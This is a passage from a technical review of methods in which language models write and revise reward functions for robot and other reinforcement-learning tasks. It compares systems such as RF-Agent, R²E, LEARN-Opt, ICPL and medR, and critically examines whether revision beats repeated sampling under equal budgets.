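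RF-Agent is still ahead without the cabinet task, but by less. Its lead over Eureka is about 12% with GPT-4o and larger with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model. RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini does slightly better than Eureka with GPT-4o. REvolve's population gives it no clear advantage over Eureka here.

Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the ant robot, to reduce the chance that the model would reproduce a suitable reward function from its training data. RF-Agent succeeded 73% of the time at making the ant lie on its back, compared with 64% for Eureka and 59% for REvolve. When the ant had to run to a checkpoint and return, RF-Agent succeeded 82% of the time, Eureka 52% and REvolve 63%.

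On ten tasks with two robot hands, each method had a larger budget of 512 candidates and used only GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent did best on most of them. On three, including stacking blocks, it matched or slightly exceeded the human-written reward functions, while the other two methods reached less than half of the human level. In the later comparison by Liu and colleagues, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 80 candidates, RF-Agent fell slightly behind Eureka on the two-handed tasks. A better search may therefore matter most when the model is weak and the budget is large.

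On four consumer graphics cards, RF-Agent needed about 9 hours per Isaac Gym task and 40 hours per two-handed task. The longer prompts add little to the cost of these runs. On the ant task, language-model use cost $0.32 for RF-Agent and $0.18 for Eureka.

### R²E: roles and a protected pool

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best functions found so far in a pool to stop the search from getting worse between rounds. A new function enters only if it scores higher than the worst of the five, which it then replaces. From the second round on, every revision starts from functions in this pool.

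The protection depends on reliable scores. The system re-tests only the final winner, using five seeds, so a mediocre function with a lucky training run can stay in the pool for the rest of the search.

Qwen3-Max writes all the revisions, but the prompt gives it one of three roles. The Explorer is given the best reward function and another from the pool, and has to try something different. The Guardian is given only the best function and adjusts it carefully, for example by rescaling components, without changing its purpose. The Evolver combines parts of two functions from the pool and makes small changes.

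The first 16 candidates have no role. After that, the division of each batch changes:

| Round | Explorer | Guardian | Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The roles changed what the model wrote. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's functions scored an average of 4.9 and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. Replacing this schedule with a fixed division of roles lowered the success rate for opening a pen with two hands from 90% to 73%.

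In one published search, two robot hands had to lift a pot to a target position, and the first batch of reward functions scored zero. The Explorer then added a bonus for moving the pot upwards and another for keeping both hands equally close to the handles. The Guardian made the reward curves less steep and limited the upward bonus, which led to a large improvement. The Evolver combined this function with another from the pool and produced the best result.

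Some of the added code is questionable. The upward bonus rewards raising the pot but doesn't penalize lowering it, so an agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by moving the pot up and down below the target height. The Evolver's function also includes an "efficiency bonus" meant to discourage unnecessary hand movement, but the code measures the distance between the hands and the handles, which another component already bases its reward on.

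Each method in the main comparison had 80 candidate reward functions. On six Isaac Gym tasks, R²E's average human-normalised score was 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. REvolve's published average is 1.85, though its results on the individual tasks average about 1.97. Without the cabinet task, the averages are 1.36 for R²E, 1.26 for RF-Agent, 1.19 for REvolve and 1.13 for Eureka. R²E was also ahead on all eight two-handed tasks. Chang and colleagues tested different pool sizes and schedules on some of the same tasks, so R²E's settings may suit these tasks better than the other methods' defaults do.

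The success rate for opening the pen also rose with the number of training runs. With the usual five rounds, it was 60% with 20 candidates, 75% with 40, 90% with 80 and 95% with 120. A pool of 16 functions lowered the rate from 90% to 56%, probably because more revisions started from weak functions. A full search with 80 candidates took between 46 minutes and about 12 hours on four graphics cards.

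### Chain of Uncertain Rewards: looking for disagreement

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, adds a check that needs no training. The language model writes several versions of each reward component, and a program measures how similar they are. One measure compares the text of the code, and the other compares its meaning with the help of a model trained on code. The uncertainty of a component is then

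U = 1 − the larger of the two similarities

If the versions look quite different (0.4) but have nearly the same meaning (0.9), U is only 0.1. When U is high, the system requests alternatives and keeps the most consistent one.

An uncertainty score can reveal components that the task description leaves unclear, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, Eureka's backwards spin penalty, which GPT-4 wrote more than once, could get a low score.

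The system then tunes the numbers in each component separately with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how a setting affects the result and uses it to choose the next value to try. Tuning components separately simplifies the search, but components interact, so a speed reward that works well alone may make a robot fall when combined with a reward for balance.

On Eureka's nine Isaac Gym tasks, Mo reports an average human-normalised score of 5.62, compared with 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward. Ma and colleagues capped scores at 3. An average of 5.62 is possible only without that cap, so a few tasks may account for much of the gap. On the 20 two-handed tasks, scored by success rate, the system reached 65.6%, compared with 55.3% for Eureka and 56.9% for Text2Reward.

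In the ablations, tuning components separately improved the Isaac Gym score by 12.4% over tuning the whole function at once. With the uncertainty check, the system reached the same performance in 20% fewer training iterations. Mo does not name the language model behind these results or give the total number of training runs, which makes it hard to compare the system with Eureka at equal compute. Mo recommends about five tuning steps. If each step requires a training run for each component, a function with four components would need 20 runs, a quarter of the number in Eureka's whole search.

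## Whether revision beats asking again

Systems that revise their reward functions usually do better than systems that ask the model only once. But revising systems also get more attempts, more training runs and often a better prompt, and any of these could explain the gain. If a model writes a good reward function half the time, four independent requests will produce at least one good one 94% of the time. A short training run for each candidate could identify a good one without revision.

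A fair test would give revision and asking again the same number of attempts, the same training and the same advice, but few studies do this. When Ma and colleagues compared revisions with an equal number of first attempts, only the revision prompt contained Eureka's three rules for reading a training record. Gao and colleagues gave every search the same number of candidate reward functions, but the searches used different prompts.

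Wang and colleagues separated these advantages more thoroughly. They used 13 environments: nine MiniGrid tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, two in which a robot arm reaches for a target and two in which a robot runs or hops. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the reward functions in the main experiment. Most conditions had ten seeds, each with its own reward function. Training lasted 3,000 episodes on the MiniGrid tasks and one of the reaching tasks, and 1,000 on the other three MuJoCo tasks.

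In the one-shot condition, the model wrote one function and an agent trained on it. In the revision condition, an agent first trained on the function for 500 episodes (200 in MuJoCo), a run that Wang and colleagues call a probe. The model then received its code, the success rate, the average reward, any automatic warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and wrote a new version. This cycle ran up to three times, stopping early if a probe reached 95% success. A new agent then trained from scratch on the final version. On MiniGrid, revision used up to four model calls and 4,500 episodes, compared with one call and 3,000 episodes for the one-shot condition.

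### How single attempts fail

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the one-shot functions. The more damaging was reward flooding, in which small bonuses for every step add up to more than the reward for the task. The agent described earlier that learned to walk in circles had trained on a function with this fault. Another function for the same task gave 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door.

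The other common fault was misreading the interface. Some functions used the wrong MiniGrid action numbers or variables that did not exist. The main cause seems to have been missing information, because when a later prompt listed all seven actions and every available variable, none of the accepted functions had these errors.

A rarer fault was weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. It is hard to tell from an unlucky training run.

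The automatic warnings follow simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the prompt includes a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it includes a warning that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule is meant to detect stalled progress, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes of probe data, so it could never trigger in the standard 500-episode probes.

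In one published example, Haiku revised the function that rewarded the agent for holding the key. Success in the probes rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%. The first revision removed the key-holding bonus. The fixed list's general advice against per-step bonuses probably prompted this change, because 29% is above the published 20% limit and should not have triggered a warning.

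### The headline gains

The table shows success rates over the last 100 training episodes for the 11 tasks that have a clear measure of success.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | With revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
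| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Reacher (arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach (arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Revision helped most on DoorKey-8×8, a version of the key-and-door task, and on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search several rooms for a key. Elsewhere the differences were smaller, and revision did slightly worse than one-shot generation on four tasks. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping at all.

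The one-shot results on DoorKey-8×8 average 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. This is close to the maximum possible for that average, so most of the reward functions must have taught the task either almost perfectly or hardly at all. A system can therefore improve the average a great deal just by avoiding the bad functions.

### Taking the gains apart

Wang and colleagues gave other procedures some of the same advantages:

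| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, with 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revision from metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision from metrics and the fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three first attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full revision | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training made no difference on DoorKey-8×8, but on KeyCorridor it accounts for 24 points of the 56-point gap between one-shot generation and full revision. This comparison favors the one-shot functions because their agents trained for all 4,500 episodes, while full revision discarded its probe agents and trained the final one for only 3,000.

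In the metrics-only condition, Haiku saw its code, the success rate and the average reward, and was asked to improve the code. On KeyCorridor, the revised reward functions did worse than those generated in one shot and about as well as no shaping.

Adding the fixed list of faults closed about two-thirds of the gap between metrics-only and full revision on DoorKey-8×8, and almost four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The list names only three faults: rewarding every step, mixing up which number stands for which action, and making the bonuses too small. It is the same for every reward function, so it doesn't diagnose what is wrong with a particular one.

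The automatic warnings are the only difference between the fixed-list condition and full revision. They appear to add 10 points on DoorKey-8×8, but 9.9 of those points come from one of the ten seeds, which reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that warnings might help in occasional hard cases, but one seed is very little evidence for this.

Best of three involves no revision. The model writes three independent functions, each gets a 500-episode probe, and the best one gets the full training run. The result on DoorKey-8×8 is close to what chance predicts. If each function works with probability 0.583, at least one of three works with probability

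1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 0.93

The measured success rate was 92.3%. Full revision scored 5 points higher on DoorKey-8×8 and 27 points higher on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant. On UnlockPickup, both methods scored 24.3%.

### The same prompt for both sides

In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave both one-shot generation and revision a prompt with the complete interface and warnings about the three faults. Each revision started from the same function as its one-shot partner and used the same training seed. They tested Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with ten pairs for each model and task.

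| Model | Task | One-shot | After revision | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
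| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

If six independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 26%. Wang and colleagues therefore used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are several tests. None of the six differences met that standard.

Revision still does better on average, with five of the six differences positive and a mean difference of about 8 points. Opus 5 on KeyCorridor is the most encouraging case, because revision raised the scores of four functions and lowered none. The other six pairs were tied, almost certainly because the first function already led to nearly perfect success. If so, the four weaker functions averaged about 61% before revision and close to 100% afterwards.

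Haiku's lower score on KeyCorridor may be partly due to the procedure. The last revision goes into the final training run without a probe, and the system never returns to an earlier version that scored better, so a bad final edit can undo earlier progress.

### A small population with the same budget

Wang and colleagues also tested a procedure that combines selection with revision. Haiku writes two functions with the complete prompt, then writes two revisions of whichever does better in a probe. It bases the revisions on the metrics, without automatic warnings. The best of the four functions gets the full training run. With probes of 375 episodes, this takes four calls and 4,500 episodes, the same as the maximum for full revision.

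On DoorKey-8×8, the population search averaged 98.4% and full revision averaged 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, they averaged 61.7% and 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Full revision did no better than the population search, which made fewer edits and kept the best version, even though full revision had more feedback and up to three successive edits.

### What ten seeds can and cannot show

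Ten seeds are enough to establish the largest effects. On DoorKey-8×8, revision reached 97.6% and unshaped training 2.3%, and neither result varied by more than a few points between seeds. Most of the disputed differences, however, are much smaller than the variation between seeds.

The Opus 5 result on KeyCorridor could not have passed the test. The test calculates how often a difference this large would arise if revision were equally likely to help or hurt in each pair. Only four pairs differed, which allows 2⁴ = 16 patterns of gains and losses. The two most extreme are all gains and all losses, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125, or 0.75 after correction for six tests. To pass, at least eight of the ten pairs would have had to differ, nearly all in the same direction.

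The confidence interval for this result excludes zero, but it comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the same ten pairs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 samples. In their experiments, the test produced false alarms about 10% of the time with small samples, twice the intended rate. They also found a significant difference between two groups of five runs of the same algorithm.

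A non-significant result doesn't show that revision has no effect either. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the number of seeds from the noise in a small pilot and the smallest improvement that would matter. DeepSeek's results on KeyCorridor can serve as the pilot. The width of the confidence interval implies that the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of about 62 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15.2 points, the usual formula gives

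7.8 × (62 ÷ 15.2)² ≈ 130 pairs

With ten pairs this noisy, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 55 points.

Smaller experiments can mislead even more. Wang and colleagues removed the warning rules one at a time and retrained with three seeds. Without the rule for stalled progress, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%, but that rule could never fire, so the whole drop was due to chance. *CRAX* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which three training runs happened to agree and gave a narrow confidence interval that 17 further runs contradicted.

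The 86.7% for revision on KeyCorridor in the main table was probably lucky too. Wang and colleagues repeated the standard revision procedure in five smaller sets of runs, with three to five seeds each, as a reference for other tests. These sets averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. The average over all 31 runs, including the original ten, is about 62%, which is still twice the one-shot result but close to the 60.1% for best of three.

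### Which reward, or which training run

To see where the variation comes from, Wang and colleagues took five reward functions for each of four tasks and trained an agent on each function with each of five seeds, giving 25 results per task. If results differ between functions but hardly at all between seeds, the choice of function matters most. The shares are estimates, and the last column shows how uncertain the first share is.

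| Task | Due to the reward function | Due to the training seed | Remainder | Interval for the reward function's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 66–100% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0–90% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% | 0–70% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% | 0–63% |

The remainder includes ordinary noise and cases where a function works with one seed but fails with another. Only the figure for DoorKey-8×8 is reasonably certain. A separate test supports it, because the success rates of ten agents trained on the same function with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

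Wang and colleagues expect revision to help on tasks like DoorKey-8×8 for this reason, since replacing a bad function changes the result. But it is an equally good reason to use selection, because if a function gives nearly the same result with every seed, a single probe is enough to recognise a good one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, a high score may depend more on the training run than on the reward function, so selecting or revising functions based on one run each would largely be a reaction to noise.

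### A false alarm in the running tasks

Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, already have dense rewards and no defined success condition. Their reported success rate was therefore always zero, while their average reward was around 2,000. This combination matched the rule for reward hacking, so the prompt contained the warning in every round. Haiku responded by removing components that had been helping the robot move.

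Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the reward falls or stagnates during the probe. The false warnings stopped, but the scores hardly changed. On HalfCheetah, one-shot functions scored 2,190, revision with the faulty warning 2,040, and revision with the new rule 2,215. On Hopper, the scores were 485, 525 and 472, in the same order. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so it isn't clear how much damage the deletions did.

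On Hopper, the main need was for more training. With the standard reward and no language model, the score rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600, the total that the faulty revision procedure used. Revision scored 525, so it would have appeared to beat the standard reward's 453 if the comparison had ignored the probe episodes.

The false alarm also shows a risk of good instruction following, because a model that trusts the diagnosis in its prompt will act on it even when it is wrong.

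### Other tests with equal budgets

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found little difference between one round and five with 80 candidates. It also compared ways of dividing just 16 candidates into rounds. Opus 5 wrote the reward functions. The number of rounds made no clear difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round did worst, so feedback helped. Revision may therefore reduce the number of candidates needed on hard tasks, though a large enough batch finds a good function without it.

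The same study took 30 design choices from different reward-design systems and turned on each separately. Only four clearly helped, including a summary of the feedback and a memory of the last four exchanges. Feedback on individual reward components did not clearly help, although removing it from Eureka had lowered scores considerably in Ma and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The newer model or the tasks could explain the difference.

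Tests on ordinary programs can isolate the feedback more cleanly. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used a placebo. After a failed program, a small coding model received one of four prompts:

- the original task again, with no mention of the failure
- its failed program and a note that it was wrong (the placebo)
- its failed program and the actual test results
- its failed program, the test results and a request to explain the fault first

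With up to eight retries, the smallest model solved 74.9% of the problems when it was only given the task again and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, scored between 80.2% and 82.8% in all four. Test results never helped significantly more than the placebo. Models that saw their failed program wrote nearly the same one again in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Revision lowered scores most for the models with the weakest first attempts, which makes sense if models get stuck on a bad start.

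Verma's results also show that the measured effect of feedback depends heavily on the baseline. With feedback, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with no retries, but 6.1 points lower than with the same number of fresh attempts.

Stronger models may use feedback better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four models five attempts at each HumanEval problem. An 8-billion-parameter model did better with fresh attempts (79.9%) than by repairing its earlier code (76.8%). Two larger models did better with repair, by 2.4 and 3.6 points, and the fourth did equally well with both. Fresh attempts were sampled more randomly than repairs, so the two methods differed in more than feedback. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) also found that repair was not always better than fresh attempts, especially with small budgets.

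Results are similarly mixed in searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 per problem on each method. Independent requests matched or beat an elaborate evolutionary system on four of nine mathematical problems. A simple method, which showed the model some earlier programs, matched or beat that system on six. The prompt mattered here too. With expert hints, the evolutionary system found a previously reported solution to one problem in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one.

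*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clear advantage for revision. With Haiku 4.5 and 64 proposals per run, programs for managing a mobile network kept improving under an evolutionary search, while independent requests brought little improvement after the first few. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) may explain why such studies disagree. It tested three search methods on five tasks with many combinations of fresh starts and revisions, and the best combination depended on the method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the method that performed worst with one start performed best with 40.

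Asking again doesn't always produce a new reward function. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that some of Eureka's candidates in the same batch differed only in their variable names. Testing each candidate also takes training time, although *ORSO* (2024) reduces this by dividing the time between candidates as training goes on, instead of training every one in full.

### What deserves the credit

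Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough estimate of what each ingredient adds. The gains in this table can't be added together, because a better prompt and a second attempt can both prevent the same bad function. The prompt and selection rows also compare separate sets of functions.

| Change | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt instead of the basic one (Haiku, one-shot) | +21 points | +21 points |
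| Opus 5 instead of Haiku (complete prompt, one-shot) | +12 points | +32 points |
| Best of three instead of one-shot (Haiku, basic prompt) | +34 points | +29 points |
| Revision instead of one-shot (complete prompt, three models) | 0 to +15 points | −6 to +16 points |

Prompt content is the best-supported explanation for the gains. The fixed list of faults made up most of the shortfall in metrics-only revision, and the complete prompt improved first attempts without any feedback. Prompt content also requires almost no extra resources, although whoever writes it has to know the interface and the likely faults.

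A stronger model helps too, but the best choice depends on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempts were better than Opus 5's on DoorKey-8×8 and much worse on KeyCorridor. Stronger models also leave less for revision to fix. For example, DeepSeek had almost no room to improve on DoorKey-8×8.

Selecting among attempts explains much of what revising systems achieve when first attempts vary widely in quality and a short probe can identify a good one. Selection also protects a revising system from its own bad edits, a protection that full revision in this study lacked.

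Revision itself probably has some effect, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The most convincing cases are Opus 5's four improved functions on KeyCorridor and the three robot-arm tasks on which feedback helped with 16 candidates. All involve a strong model and a task that its first attempts had not solved. For a weak model, the experiments with Haiku and with small coding models suggest trying a better prompt and several fresh attempts before revision.

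## Judging a reward without a trusted score

Most of the systems described so far depend on a fitness score written by a person, which can be as hard to write as the reward function. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) makes this point about a racing game and replaces the score with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to choose between trained drivers. In place of a score written by a person, other researchers have tried measurements written by a language model, human preferences, patient records and lists of grading criteria.

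### How errors in the score reach the reward

Because the fitness score guides both selection and revision, neither step will correct something that the score leaves out, such as how hard a robot's feet hit the ground. Selection can also amplify errors, because it favours candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 80 candidates then scores about 3.4 points above the mean, but on average half of that lead is error. A system like Eureka then bases its revisions on that candidate. Retraining the winner with new seeds can expose a lucky training run, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

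### LEARN-Opt: a model that writes the measurements

Cardenoso and Caarls, in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had the language model write the score as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and a one-sentence goal, but no source code and no fitness function. The first round goes like this:

1. The model writes eight reward functions. The system runs quick tests on the code and returns any errors for repair.
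2. The system trains a policy on each function and records the resulting states and actions in a table.
3. The model describes what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it.
4. The model writes the measurement as a Python function, along with a second function that ranks the candidates. Together, these two functions form an analyser.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 until there are three analysers, the system lets each one vote for a candidate, and the majority wins.

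Later rounds use the same analysers, and the model revises the winning function after seeing its measurements.

The vote offers some protection against a single odd measurement. If each analyser independently picked the right candidate 70% of the time, at least two of the three would do so 78% of the time. But one model writes all three from the same description, so any misunderstanding of the task is likely to affect all of them.

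Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five robot tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Eureka kept its human-written metrics. The researchers then trained new policies on each final reward function with four new seeds and scored these policies with the human-written metrics. Lower numbers are better in the first two rows of the table, and higher numbers are better in the rest.

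| Task and metric | Original reward | Eureka, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (squared error × 1,000) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
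| Cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The best run of each system beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, but the average run did worse than the original on all five. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. However, they identified the best of the ten runs with the same human-written metrics that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. A user without such metrics would need another way to choose. The researchers also used human metrics from three of these tasks to decide how many analysers and measurements the system should have.

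Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor result on the cabinet task to a mismatch between the task and the source code in Eureka's prompt, so the score probably has little to do with it. They gave LEARN-Opt a description they had compiled by hand instead.

### Peak and generalisation performance

The table shows what Cardenoso and Caarls call generalisation performance, the average score over new seeds. Peak performance is the score when training repeats the seed used during the search. Peak performance matters to someone who needs only one working policy, because they can keep the lucky one, while generalisation matters if the reward function will be used again.

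LEARN-Opt's reward functions for the cabinet task averaged 0.36 on the seed used in the search but 0.15 on new seeds, so the search had partly adapted them to one training run.

The researchers then gave LEARN-Opt the human metrics and left the rest of the system unchanged. This mainly made bad runs rarer. On the ant task, average generalisation performance rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet averages hardly changed, and the pole task got slightly worse. Average peak performance now exceeded that of the original reward on every task except the humanoid. The best runs gained little, and on the ant task the best run fell from 8.07 to 7.49. A trusted score therefore seems to matter most to someone who can run only one search.

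### People as judges

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. The conventional way to turn their judgements into a reward is to train a neural network on their comparisons, but this can take thousands of comparisons even for simple tasks.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of human comparisons to a language model instead. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six executable reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and makes a video of it. A person picks the best and worst videos. GPT-4 then receives the code and training records for both, along with a history of earlier winners, and writes six new functions. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

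The researchers first simulated the person with a program that picked the candidates with the highest and lowest task scores. On the ant task, ICPL reached 12.0 with 49 comparisons, while the best of three conventional methods reached 8.5 with 15,000. Eureka, which shows the model the scores themselves, reached 10.9 with as many candidates as ICPL. Much of the lead over the conventional methods comes from what GPT-4 already knew, because 30 reward functions written without any feedback reached 9.4. Each figure is the best of five searches, without retraining, so it includes some luck.

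Real people are less consistent than a program. Five volunteers, who had never seen the tasks before, judged videos for five tasks:

| Task | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

On every task, the volunteers' choices led to higher scores than no feedback, but by only about 1% on two of them. The searches the volunteers guided also used GPT-4o, while the other two columns appear to come from the older GPT-4, so the model may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was obeying.

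Preferences are most useful where no good score exists. When asked to make a humanoid jump like a person, the model often produced one that raised one leg and pushed off with the other. This would have passed if jumps were scored by height. In the first round, a volunteer chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth round, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to one developed without feedback. They all compared the same pair of videos, as in Eureka's experiment with human comments, so the vote is limited evidence about the method. Judges also have to wait several hours between rounds while the policies train.

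### Preferences about who caused a crash

*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to testing self-driving software. It trains simulated cars to provoke accidents, but an accident counts only if the software under test is at fault, which is hard to express as a formula. GPT-4o writes six reward functions for each type of accident, and a person chooses the best and worst using videos and written criteria.

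A second stage trains a neural network on pairs of recorded attempts, one with the intended accident and one without. If the network gives the two attempts total rewards of A and B, its predicted probability that the first is better is

exp(A) ÷ (exp(A) + exp(B))

Training raises this probability for the attempts with the intended accident. The network then helps to train the cars alongside GPT-4o's reward function.

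In one motorway test, the second stage raised the share of runs with the intended left-lane-change accident from 32% to 89%, the largest gain among 36 combinations of road, software, accident type and number of cars. For right lane changes in the same test, the share rose only from 11% to 12%, and on a roundabout the second stage sometimes left the share unchanged or lowered it slightly. The same criteria appear to be used both to sort the attempts into good and bad and to count successes, so the high rate depends on those criteria assigning fault correctly.

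### Medicine, where no trial runs are possible

Researchers cannot let an agent experiment on patients, so they train policies on hospital records, which show only what happened under the treatments doctors chose. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) designed rewards for three kinds of intensive care: treating sepsis (7,501 patients), setting a ventilator (2,168) and setting the dialysis dose (857).

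In their system, medR, a language model chooses important measurements from the records, and clinicians check the choice. The model then writes several reward functions of the form

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − cost of treatment

The potential Φ is higher when the patient's measurements are healthy and recent, and it shrinks over time. The system selects a candidate by checking how strongly its total reward correlates with three things in the records: survival with stable organ function, recent measurements, and improvement with low doses.

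This is the shaping formula of Ng and colleagues, but here it makes up the whole reward apart from the treatment cost. The potentials in the middle still cancel, so only the first and last states count. Xu and colleagues expect the shrinking potential to encourage early recovery. But if two records have the same length and the same first and last states, this part of the reward is the same whether the patient recovers on the first day or in the last hour.

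The main comparison uses weighted importance sampling to estimate how well each policy would have done. This method reuses the patient records and gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment the policy would probably have chosen. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Source of the reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' recorded decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
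| Written by people, survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Written by people, step-by-step improvement | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Code written in one pass by GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Code written in one pass by Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

medR did better than the one-pass code on all three tasks, although GPT-4 is an older model than GPT-5. But it also had several candidates to choose from, while each one-pass model had a single attempt. On dialysis, medR's 95% confidence interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5, which covers every other policy's estimate in that column except the doctors'.

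A more serious problem is that the scores are totals of another reward function, written by DeepSeek-R1, so they measure only how well each policy satisfies that function. If it penalises high doses, for example, policies trained to avoid them will score higher whether or not patients benefit. Xu and colleagues report that medR improves on the doctors by 77% for sepsis, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every patient's total would change the percentage without changing any treatment.

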